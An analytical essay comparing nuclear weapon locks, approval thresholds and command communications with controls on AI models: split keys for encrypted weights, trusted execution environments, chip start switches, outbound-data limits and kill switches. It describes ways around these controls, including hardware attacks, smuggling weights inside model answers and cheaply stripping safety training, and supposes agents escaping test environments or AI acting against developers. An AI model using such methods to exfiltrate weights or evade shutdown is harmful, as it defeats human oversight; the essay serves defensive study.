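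Several specialists thought Sagan's warning went too far or needed qualifying. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He separated failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common outside cause. Among approvers, a junior manager might sign because the chief executive has signed, which would be a failure of the first kind, or a forged document might fool them both, which would be a failure of the second. Secret simultaneous votes would help with the first kind but not the second. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agreed that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but said that adding a redundant part still generally lowers the chance of failure.

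Bunn added that a larger force can control insiders better. A small group may not have enough people for a two-person rule, let alone the three-person rule that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among twenty probably could not. He wanted to settle the question with mock attacks like those American nuclear sites already run. An AI company could test its approvers more cheaply by sending them bogus requests and recording how many they reject when two, three or five people have to sign.

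### Starting and stopping

Shamir pointed out that a suitable threshold lets a majority act and also gives a large enough minority the power to block. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders can block an action by withholding their pieces, but only before it happens. Withholding approval can't stop a model that is already running, so stopping one requires a separate mechanism with its own threshold.

Suppose any one of the same five holders can stop a model. The stop fails only if all five are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.0000003. But a compromised holder could also stop the model needlessly, and the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 0.096. Requiring two people would reduce the chance of misuse to 0.0038 and raise the chance of a failed stop to 0.00003. On these figures, letting one person stop the model is the better rule only if a failed stop would do at least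 about 3,100 times as much harm as a needless one.

That comparison assumes there is time to find people. If somebody has to stop the model within ten minutes, each holder might be unreachable half the time. A stop that needs one person would then fail with probability 0.03, and a stop that needs two would fail with probability 0.19, so the one-person rule would be better even if a failed stop and a needless stop did equal harm. The case for letting one person stop a model therefore rests mainly on speed. A company could keep that speed and limit misuse by letting one person pause a model for a few hours and requiring a second person to keep it off.

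Shared faults matter here too. If there is a 0.005 chance that a network failure cuts off all five holders, the chance of a failed stop rises from 0.0000003 to about 0.005. Adding a sixth holder on the same network would barely reduce that risk. A switch that someone can reach on foot would help much more.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes software that applies different rules to halting and resuming AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs. The software halts an agent automatically when its behaviour drifts too far from an agreed baseline. It can also resume the agent automatically if the drift soon subsides, but if the drift persists, resuming requires a signed human decision. An organisation can require signatures from k of n people for that decision.

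Fernandez tested the signature rule with three keys. He ran seven situations 1,000 times each, including too few signatures, a forged signature and one person signing twice. The software correctly accepted or rejected the signatures in all 7,000 runs. The test shows that the software counts signatures properly, but not that the signers are independent, since a program generated all three keys and no people took part. Fernandez argues that the effort an attack takes rises in proportion to k, the number of signatures required, which is true only if the attacker has to steal each key separately.

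In another of his experiments, a preset rule stood in for the human decision-maker. Under its default settings, the rule approved all 1,800 requests to resume a halted agent, each with a valid signature.

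## Locks on weapons, and locks on model weights and chips

An approval rule doesn't work if people can act without approval. A pilot in an armed aircraft can take off without asking anyone, and an engineer with a readable copy of a model can run it alone. Enforcing the rule requires a lock. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, after officials saw that some were poorly guarded.

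### One sentry and a row of bombers

In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear weapons sites in Western Europe with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that at a West German airbase, Agnew found a young American soldier guarding German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked him what he would do if the German pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

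Only the president could lawfully authorise the use of those weapons, but the German pilots were able to use them. A possible remedy already existed at Sandia National Laboratories. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to a safety problem with demolition charges. Engineers could protect other weapons from accidents with sensors that responded only to a distinctive event, such as the acceleration of a launch, but a charge that soldiers carry to its target goes through no such event. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had therefore invented a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew had heard about the switch in a routine briefing that year. After the trip he realised that it could also restrict the use of a weapon to people who knew the pulses.

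Sandia called the lock a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive". More seriously, according to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), officers resented the idea that the country couldn't trust its own military, and they feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in war. They eventually came to favor locks because the army could then place nuclear arms close to the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

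### What Kennedy ordered

John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 on 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis began. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, nevertheless presents the order as a response to that crisis.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal and political demand for American control, stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought existing safeguards had partly achieved the first. The last was impossible until engineers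 could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, whether American or allied forces would use it. It would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that couldn't take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner had no solution yet for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile too small for the available hardware.

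He also told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code. If an emergency required it, even the American officer guarding the weapons could have it, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the locks. A careless decision about who holds the code can therefore remove most of a PAL's value, even with the lock still installed.

### Longer codes and fewer guesses

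The first electronic codes had four digits. According to Anderson's chapter, they grew to six and then twelve as the options for arming weapons became more complicated. Length alone gives modest protection. Someone who can try one four-digit code every ten seconds will get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Limiting the number of tries helps far more. With a six-digit code and a limit of five attempts, for example, the chance of guessing correctly is 5 in a million. According to Bellovin, a modern PAL permanently disables the weapon after too many wrong codes.

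Engineers also had to decide how many weapons should share a code. Anderson explains that a single code for the whole arsenal was unacceptable because a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn it. Separate codes for several thousand weapons would have been very hard to distribute in a war. Small batches could share a code, and the president needed a master instruction that would unlock chosen batches. American systems now derive each weapon's code from a master code through a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, so a technician who learns one weapon's code can't work out the others.

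The locks spread slowly. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none, and in 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, by Bellovin's account. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of the technology in 1971. It preferred to have people watch one another, and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

### Why a buried lock is hard to bypass

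A skilled person could bypass early PALs without the code, though with difficulty. Some had false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type, and one weapons designer described doing so as very difficult.

The internal design of a PAL is secret, and Bellovin stresses that his explanation is conjecture pieced together from published work on weapon safety. He thinks a PAL interrupts something a warhead needs to detonate, most likely the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The lock sits deep inside a tamper-resistant skin, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to reach it. Taking the lock apart wouldn't reveal the code, because the vital secret isn't stored there. The general rule he draws for computer security is to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it.

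Some weapons also have devices that can disable them. The Department of Defense describes one that senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically destroys them, and another that lets a person disable the warhead by hand. According to Anderson's chapter, designers aim to ensure that someone who has the weapon, a full set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory still cannot detonate it without the code. They assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one working. Engineers also protect the devices that hold the codes. After tests on one device showed that chip fragments a millimetre wide could survive its protective explosion, they rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart.

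Accidents require a different safeguard. The two switches inside a modern warhead, one for human intent and one for the flight path, are called strong links. They are built to survive fire, impact and high voltage without closing. Designers place them next to a weak link so that both are exposed to the same fire. The weak link is a part that the warhead needs in order to detonate, and it fails early when heated or crushed. In a burning aircraft, it should fail while the strong links still hold, leaving the warhead unable to detonate.

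A strong link also requires a coded signal, but the code isn't secret. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning or a damaged circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and a single wrong bit locks the switch. This protects against accidents, but not against a thief who has looked up the pattern.

Sandia insisted on keeping safety devices and PALs separate. Stevens explains that both are open switches in the arming circuit, but that they should close at different times. A PAL should close as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until nobody can call back the attack. The Air Force once gave up a safety switch's protection for convenience, on some older F-4 aircraft that couldn't send the safety signal to their B61 bombs in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crews to send the signal on the ground when they entered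 the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, and the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled.

### Submarines and the eight zeros

The US Navy resisted coded locks the longest. Bellovin dates the use-control system on American submarine missiles to 1997 at the latest, about 35 years after Kennedy's order. Until then, the safeguards against a crew launching on its own were procedures and fellow officers. Crews now also need an authorisation code from outside the submarine. The Department of Defense classes this as coded control of the weapon system, which is different from a PAL on each warhead.

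British submarines can fire their missiles without a code from outside. Anderson writes that the British government worried about the American approach because, if an attack killed the president and every lawful successor, a submarine might survive with missiles its commander could not arm. British crews therefore keep what they need to arm the missiles in safes on board, along with a letter of instructions from the prime minister, and can fire if the officers agree. This favours the "always" side of the always/never dilemma and makes the character of a few officers the main protection against an unauthorised launch.

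America's Minuteman missiles eventually got coded locks. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. Bellovin (2025) says in *When your security is too secure* that the locks were meant to restrain launch crews, because the rule that two officers must turn separate keys was weaker than it looked. He has read that crews worked out how one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string. Senior officers had the codes, so the locks did not restrain them.

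Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. If so, the locks did nothing for years while successive presidents believed they worked. The Air Force denied Blair's account, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

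The two statements may not contradict each other. Nobody has ever enabled a Minuteman missile for a wartime launch, so the denial, read literally, would be true whatever the codes were. Blair also put the point differently in a 2014 email quoted by Burr, saying that the missiles lacked locking codes until 1977. The dispute is about what War on the Rocks calls enabling codes, which unlock missiles. PAL codes unlock warheads, so Blair's claim, even if correct, does not apply to the PALs in Europe.

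Bellovin accepts Blair's account and attributes much of the resistance to politics. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as an insult. Jon Callas, writing in the same exchange, gives a simpler reason: a force meant to deter an attack must above all be available. People who see a lock as an obstacle have a reason to set it to a trivial code. An AI company's engineers, with a service to keep running, could easily come to feel the same way about a key that takes four colleagues to assemble. Anyone relying on such a lock should check that it exists and how it is set.

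### Encrypted weights

An AI company can lock a weights file by encrypting it, which makes the file useless without a key. It can then split the key among several holders, as in Shamir's scheme. In one respect this is a better lock than a PAL. A sufficiently skilled thief might rebuild a stolen warhead, which still contains its nuclear material, but couldn't recover the weights from a well-encrypted file without the key. However, the company has to decrypt the model on some machine to use it, because computers can't yet run a large encrypted model at a practical speed.

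A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator, is meant to make that machine safe. Nvidia has offered one on its leading AI chips since the H100. In a multi-party version, the operator first loads the encrypted weights and a program that can answer questions but has no function for exporting the weights. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs a statement that this exact program is running in protected mode, a step called attestation. Each key holder compares the fingerprint with that of a program they have already inspected. If the two match, the holder sends a piece of the key, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it. Once enough pieces have arrived, the program rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions. If the machine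 loses power, the key and the decrypted weights disappear, leaving only the encrypted file.

The holders are approving a program, so they have to read it or trust someone who has, because a program with a hidden export function would still have a valid fingerprint. The company also updates its software often, and every new version has to be inspected and approved again. Holders who get a request every week may soon stop reading the programs they approve.

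The chips are a weaker point. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest trusted execution environments, and forge the evidence that Nvidia's protected mode was on. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of the host machine break into protected programs without touching the hardware. AMD had already issued a fix.

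PAL designers assume that a thief has the weapon and the tools to work on it, a case that chip makers exclude. Trusted execution environments are therefore useful against a remote intruder, or a cloud provider's administrator who never enters the building, but on present evidence they can't be the main defence against whoever owns the data centre. Guards, cameras and a two-person rule at the rack have to protect against physical tampering.

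### Chips that wait for signatures

Encryption protects a model that already exists, but controlling the training of a new one requires a lock on the chips. Sastry and colleagues' "start switch" proposal would modify AI chips and their software so that they begin a job only when every party has signed it cryptographically. The parties might be a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body.

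A developer would send each party a package containing the code and settings for a training run to review. A party that approves signs a fingerprint of the package with its private key. The chips hold the matching public keys, which can check signatures but not create them. They will not start the run if a signature is missing or the package has changed, so the developer could not get approval for one run and then start a different one.

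Requiring every signature makes this an n-of-n scheme. If each of five parties is unreachable 5% of the time, at least one will be unreachable 23% of the time. A delay of a day or two matters little for a training run that lasts months. A party that refuses on purpose is a bigger problem, and this worries Sastry and colleagues. Their proposal spreads power in that no company could take a huge risk by itself, but it also gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. They note that vetoes meant to protect the people affected by a project have often blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the purpose of the vetoes. A k-of-n rule would reduce this problem, but some parties could then be outvoted on a risk they consider unacceptable.

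Voters can't judge a training run without knowing something about its size, data and purpose, but companies treat many of these details as trade secrets, and some may involve private information about individuals. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company might prove that a run will stay below an agreed amount of computing power without disclosing the model's design. It is much harder to see how a proof could show that the finished model will be safe, because nobody knows that in advance.

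A chip also needs a way to detect when the rule applies. Most work on AI chips is harmless, and a developer could try to split one large run into many small jobs that need no signatures. Sastry and colleagues describe another control that would help and requires no votes, in which chips could exchange data at full speed only within a group authorised beforehand, and very slowly with any others. The owner of a small cluster would notice no difference, but couldn't link thousands of chips efficiently enough to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues leave the right speed limit to further research.

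Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine several of these controls. In the design that James Petrie and colleagues published in 2025, each AI chip has a second processor that monitors it and can block work that breaks the rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and responds to tampering, much as the skin of a warhead protects a PAL. "Flexible" means that the parties can agree on new rules after the chips have been sold. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) lists two rules that such hardware might enforce: logging training runs, and capping the computing power available to jobs whose nature can't be verified. The hardware could also enforce licences that expire unless a regulator renews them.

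The flexibility is useful because nobody knows which training runs will look dangerous in five years. It also makes the power to change the rules the most valuable target in the system. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a remote shutdown mechanism against the computing infrastructure it was meant to protect. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many signatures as starting the riskiest run.

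None of this applies to chips without the hardware, and companies have already installed a great many of those. Even a strict law would miss some chips. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In Bellovin's terms, chips are on the mandatory path because no model runs without them, but a locked chip is not on that path if the developer can buy an unlocked one. Sastry and colleagues expect chip controls to weaken gradually. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires, and new methods may let developers spread one training run over several smaller data centres. The most capable models at any given time will probably still need enormous clusters, so the controls should stay effective longest for those models.

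### One decrypted copy is enough

Separate locks protect model weights less well than they protect warheads, because weights can be copied. If a country has 100 warheads, each with its own PAL, a thief who steals one and defeats its lock has one working warhead. If an AI company keeps 100 encrypted copies of a model in different data centres, each with its own key, a thief who decrypts one has the entire model.

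More locked copies therefore mean more risk. If each copy independently has a 0.001 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 100 leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. With the same odds, the country with 100 warheads would expect to lose one warhead every ten years, but the company would have almost a one in ten chance each year of losing control of the model for good. Holding fewer copies may protect the company more than putting a better lock on each.

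Because a model is in constant use, its lock also stays open much longer than a PAL does. The weights sit decrypted in the memory of many machines for months, and even a careful approval process does not protect them from someone who breaks into one of those machines a week later.

### Using the size of the file

Because a model's weights are far larger than the answers it gives, a company can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that copying them takes long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They are less like a PAL than like what the Department of Defense calls "delay" in guarding nuclear weapons, which means slowing intruders to give guards time to respond.

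A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the transfer rate. A thief can shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, which usually reduces the model's quality only somewhat.

| Outgoing rate | Full file (2 TB) | Reduced file (0.5 TB) |
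|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A company can base the limit on how quickly it expects to detect a theft. If it is confident of noticing within 30 days, the reduced file must take more than 30 days to transfer out, so the limit has to be below about 1.5 megabits per second.

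A popular service sends out far more than that. If it produces 10,000 answers a second, each about 4,000 bytes long, it sends 40 megabytes per second, and the full file could leave in 14 hours. The company can't cap the total that tightly without cutting off its customers, but it can send answers through a text-only channel and put the strict limit on everything else. An intruder might then hide pieces of the weights in the answers. If 1% of the outgoing text were stolen data, the reduced file would still get out in about two weeks, so the company would also need to check that the model produced the text leaving the building.

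A limit on outgoing data also works only if there is no other way to take the weights out. An intruder who can draw on ten data centres at once copies the file ten times as fast, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes. The limit does not stop people from training a new model on the old one's answers, which requires no access to the weights. Outgoing-data limits are still among the more practical measures here, because they need no new chips and keep working after the file has been decrypted. But they only slow a thief down, so they help only if the company can detect the theft and cut the connection before the copying is finished.

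### Models that anyone can download

Publishing the weights removes all of these locks. By 2025, according to Gomes, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million of them. Free software lets people run reduced versions on home computers. The safeguards trained into a model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, don't replace a lock. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to do this.

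Qi and colleagues also succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never published, because OpenAI let customers train it further. Withholding weights therefore solves only part of the problem. Gomes argues that it also does harm, because it makes poorer countries depend on a few foreign companies and pushes users towards services that nobody monitors. He would allow weights to be distributed widely and put the controls into the hardware, through FlexHEGs and trusted execution environments.

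The point about customer training is sound, but a company can monitor what its customers train and stop them, which it can't do once they have downloaded the weights. Hardware controls also fit large operations better than small ones. They could restrict someone who needs a data centre to run a published model for millions of users, but not someone running a reduced version at home, unless governments put locks into ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues advise excluding consumer hardware from such controls altogether. Meanwhile, small machines can do more and more work. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

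Published models also reduce the value of locking unpublished ones. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as capable, a thief gains little from stealing a company's best. A multi-party lock protects only the abilities that no published model has, and only until somebody publishes a model that has them. A company's approvers have no say over whether another developer publishes its weights.

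## Getting a genuine order through

Locks and approval rules determine who can give an order. The order then has to reach the people or machines that carry it out, perhaps while an enemy tries to block it or send a false one. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that communications are often a military's biggest vulnerability and therefore a prime target, although most analysts overlook this.

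A useful order has to arrive, come from someone entitled to give it, and be unaltered. Any of these can fail on its own. An enemy can stop a genuine order by cutting a cable, or take over a transmitter and send a false order that arrives intact. Static on a radio link could change one character of a genuine order and give a crew the wrong launch time. A second cable helps only with the first problem.

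Authenticating an order is separate from keeping it secret. The War Zone's *We Heard What It Sounds Like Just Before a B-52 Begins the End of the World Last Night* describes how an aircraft enthusiast recorded a bomber crew reading back a long emergency message over an unencrypted channel during an exercise. A listener could copy the characters but couldn't compose a new order without the codes that prove its origin.

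### One short message, many routes

An Emergency Action Message can be as short as 150 characters because it doesn't have to describe an attack. It only has to identify a plan that the crews already hold. Short messages are especially useful for reaching submarines, because radio waves fade quickly in seawater. The depth at which a signal falls to 37% of its strength is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi f \mu \sigma}}$$

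where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of water and σ its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in the sea. At 300 megahertz, a frequency some military satellites use, δ is about 1.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency band, it is 1.8 metres, so a powerful transmitter can reach an antenna some way below the surface. But such a low frequency carries very little data. At 50 bits per second, a 150-character message takes about 24 seconds to send and a one-megabyte document would take 44 hours.

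The same order goes out over many routes. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* lists radio waves that follow the ground, waves that bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays through aircraft and satellites, on frequencies from very low to extremely high. Other routes include telephone lines and undersea cables. The variety of routes matters as much as their number, because a nuclear explosion that disturbs the upper atmosphere may block some radio signals without harming a buried cable. The Department of Defense expects some links to keep working through such effects and others to drop out for minutes or hours. It also requires critical equipment to withstand a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics.

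Two types of aircraft can take over from the command centres on the ground. The Air Force always keeps one E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, ready to take off within minutes from a randomly chosen base. The smaller E-6B can replace Strategic Command's headquarters, relay orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and launch Minuteman missiles itself by radio. The United States also developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System in 1961. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a device that a long-range missile would carry aloft to broadcast launch codes when leaders had no other way to send them.

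Nobody outside the government knows how well all this would work in a war. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he couldn't really explain why the system was so reliable, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier through many different pathways. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question whether the links designed to survive an attack would do so.

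Strategic Command tests the chain by starting missile test flights with an exercise message where feasible, so that the tests include receiving, decoding and authenticating an order. It also grades the radio link between its airborne launch system and the silos, rating a connection rate of 99% as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute thinks these figures may give false confidence. Strategic Command measures how reliably crews receive and carry out orders, but leaves the result out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. In his example, if a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85% of the time, the combined reliability is only 76.5%. He also cites a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, that no single number can describe communications during a nuclear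 war. The chance of a message getting through would change from minute to minute as aircraft moved out of range, satellites lost their ground stations and generators ran out of fuel.

### More routes, more ways in

Each additional route makes a genuine order more likely to arrive, but it also gives an intruder another place to enter. Suppose there are five independent routes, and that during an attack each has a 0.7 probability of working and a 0.01 probability of being controlled by an intruder. Assume for now that the recipients have no codes to check and that they believe whatever arrives.

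| Rule for accepting an order | Genuine order fails | Intruder can send a false order |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives on the only route | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| It arrives on any one of five routes | 0.0024 | 0.049 |
| It arrives on at least two of five routes | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Using five routes instead of one makes a failed delivery about 120 times less likely, but a false order almost five times more likely. Requiring two of the five routes to agree makes both less likely than with a single route. After the Pentagon found a weakness in a naval transmitter, the US Navy adopted a similar rule that requires submarine crews to verify an unexpected launch order through a second source.

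Strong authentication makes it much safer to add routes, because an intruder who controls a route must also obtain valid codes to forge an order. Without them, the intruder can only jam, delay or discard messages on that route, and genuine orders can still arrive by other routes.

But the order has to be authenticated at the last step. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (New York Times, reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017), former launch officer Bruce Blair points out that a Minuteman missile responds to a short stream of computer code whatever its source. The crew authenticates the president's order, but an intruder on the line between the crew and the missile would need only that code.

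The Pentagon's move to internet protocols is likely to give attackers more ways in. One of its own reports, quoted in VICE News' *The plan to make America’s nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, warned against making new nuclear capabilities "networked by default", because each connection gives attackers more targets.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

Just before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, a squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of its Minuteman missiles. A lieutenant phoned a support centre to say that the crew had no idea what was happening.

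The squadron's five launch control centres normally take turns querying each missile electronically about its condition. An Air Force spokesman explained in Cronk (2010), *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, that one centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot. The signals then blocked one another, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compares to 50 people trying to talk at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was not fully inserted. The gap was an eighth of an inch according to Burns (2013), *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, or half that according to VICE News. VICE News adds that a maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier.

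The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre, which normally controls ten, and soon reconnected all but one of the centres to the network. Security teams spent several hours checking every silo in person.

The five centres were meant to back one another up, but they shared a communications system, so one card could disable them all. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, said in a panel discussion covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had seen an individual missile lose contact perhaps three or four times in 300 day-long shifts. If missiles lost contact independently at close to that rate, 50 would almost never do so at once.

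People disagree about how much control the Air Force lost. It told the Associated Press (2010) that it could have launched the missiles throughout the blackout. Blair wrote that the crews could not have fired them, or known whether an enemy was trying to. Both statements can be true, because the airborne launch system reaches the silos by radio, not through the buried cables the crews use. The ability to stop a launch seems to have had less protection. VICE News reports that the crews could not have halted an unauthorised launch during it, although the Air Force insists there was never any danger of one.

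The Air Force had already lost contact with a whole squadron twice in 1998, once while workers were installing new circuit cards. Burns reports that the Air Force never adopted some of the recommendations from that year. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any, to check that all of them were fully inserted. The investigators thought this might have completely prevented the 2010 failure.

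Barack Obama ordered an inquiry into whether hackers could break into the system. Blair says investigators found internet connections at the silos through which hackers could have disabled the missiles' guidance. But Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the classified report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

### Finding who can stop a model

A missile crew waits for orders, but an order to restrict or halt an AI model may have no obvious recipient, because several organisations can each control part of the system. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from the chips to the communications network. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", an organisation with the technical control to carry out the order.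 It may be neither the technology's developer nor its owner. Who would receive the order has become a more pressing question as American politicians propose laws requiring kill switches.

For an AI agent running on rented computers, the options might look like this:

| Level | Who might control it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the data centre |
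| Model | Developer or cloud provider | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Agent software | Company using the agent | Cancel one agent's passwords | Disable every agent |
| Network | Internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to close an account. If an agent has escaped a test environment without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together, and more disruption may be justified.

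Suppose an agent starts attacking other companies' computers on a Saturday night. Someone has to find out where it is running, choose the least disruptive action that would stop it, identify who can take that action, reach them and confirm that the action worked. If each of these five steps succeeds in time with probability 0.95, all five succeed with probability 0.77. A second telephone line would improve only one step, while a list drawn up in advance, showing who controls what and how to reach them at night, would help with more.

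Stopping copies of a model is also harder than launching missiles in one respect. Two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews are enough for a launch, so an order can succeed even if it doesn't reach the other three. But if an agent has copied itself to computers at three companies, all three have to act. If each independently has a 0.9 probability of acting in time, the chance of stopping every copy is 0.73.

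### Why authentication costs less

Checking that a stop order is genuine should be much easier than checking a launch order. A missile crew's sealed card works because the crew and the sender hold matching secrets, which someone has to make, deliver and guard. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* describes the specialists who do similar work for the codes inside the Minuteman system. They install launch, communication and inhibit codes at the control centres and the missiles, and some of these codes are physical objects.

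The Air Force changes the codes every year. Opening a silo to do so took up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reports that crews changed the codes across the whole force from their control centres for the first time. This saved about 70,000 hours of work, or roughly 156 for each of the 450 silos. The upgrade that made this possible began in 2004.

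With digital signatures, like those proposed for AI chips, the sender and recipient don't need to share a secret. Only the sender has the private key, and a company can put the public key on 10,000 machines without giving a thief anything that helps forge an order. The recipient can check with one calculation that an order is genuine and unaltered. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, and an ordinary laptop can check thousands of them a second.

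The machines need the correct public key in advance, because an intruder who replaces it can sign orders that the machines will accept. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise someone could record a genuine order to restart a model and resend it after a later shutdown, when its signature would still be valid. Even with these precautions, a signature shows only that someone used the private key, and that person may not be its rightful owner.

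Signing an order does not help deliver it. An AI company's office network and its cloud console, a web page for controlling rented computers, may share one login system. If that system fails, a correctly signed order may be unable to reach the machines.

### When the repair tools fail too

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 showed how serious the failure of a shared channel can be. The company's services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, were down for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a routine maintenance command had caused the outage. The command was meant to measure the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, but it cut every connection in the backbone instead. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it, but the program had a bug.

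An automatic precaution then made things worse. Facebook's smaller facilities run servers that translate web names into numerical addresses. If one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet, because the most likely cause is a fault in its own connection. When the backbone went down, all the servers did this at once, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.

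Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and their out-of-band access, a separate backup connection, was also down. Many of their repair tools failed because they relied on the company's name servers, which were unreachable. The company sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to change even with physical access.

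Restoring service too quickly could have caused new failures. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have put the electrical systems at risk. Engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually from "storm" drills, in which the company took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though never the entire backbone.

If Facebook had needed to stop a dangerous AI agent that afternoon, its staff might have had no working console to do it from. The outage would have kept the agent off the internet, but the agent might have kept running on a disconnected computer. The Air Force had an aircraft that could reach the silos by radio, but Facebook lost its second route along with the first and did not explain why.

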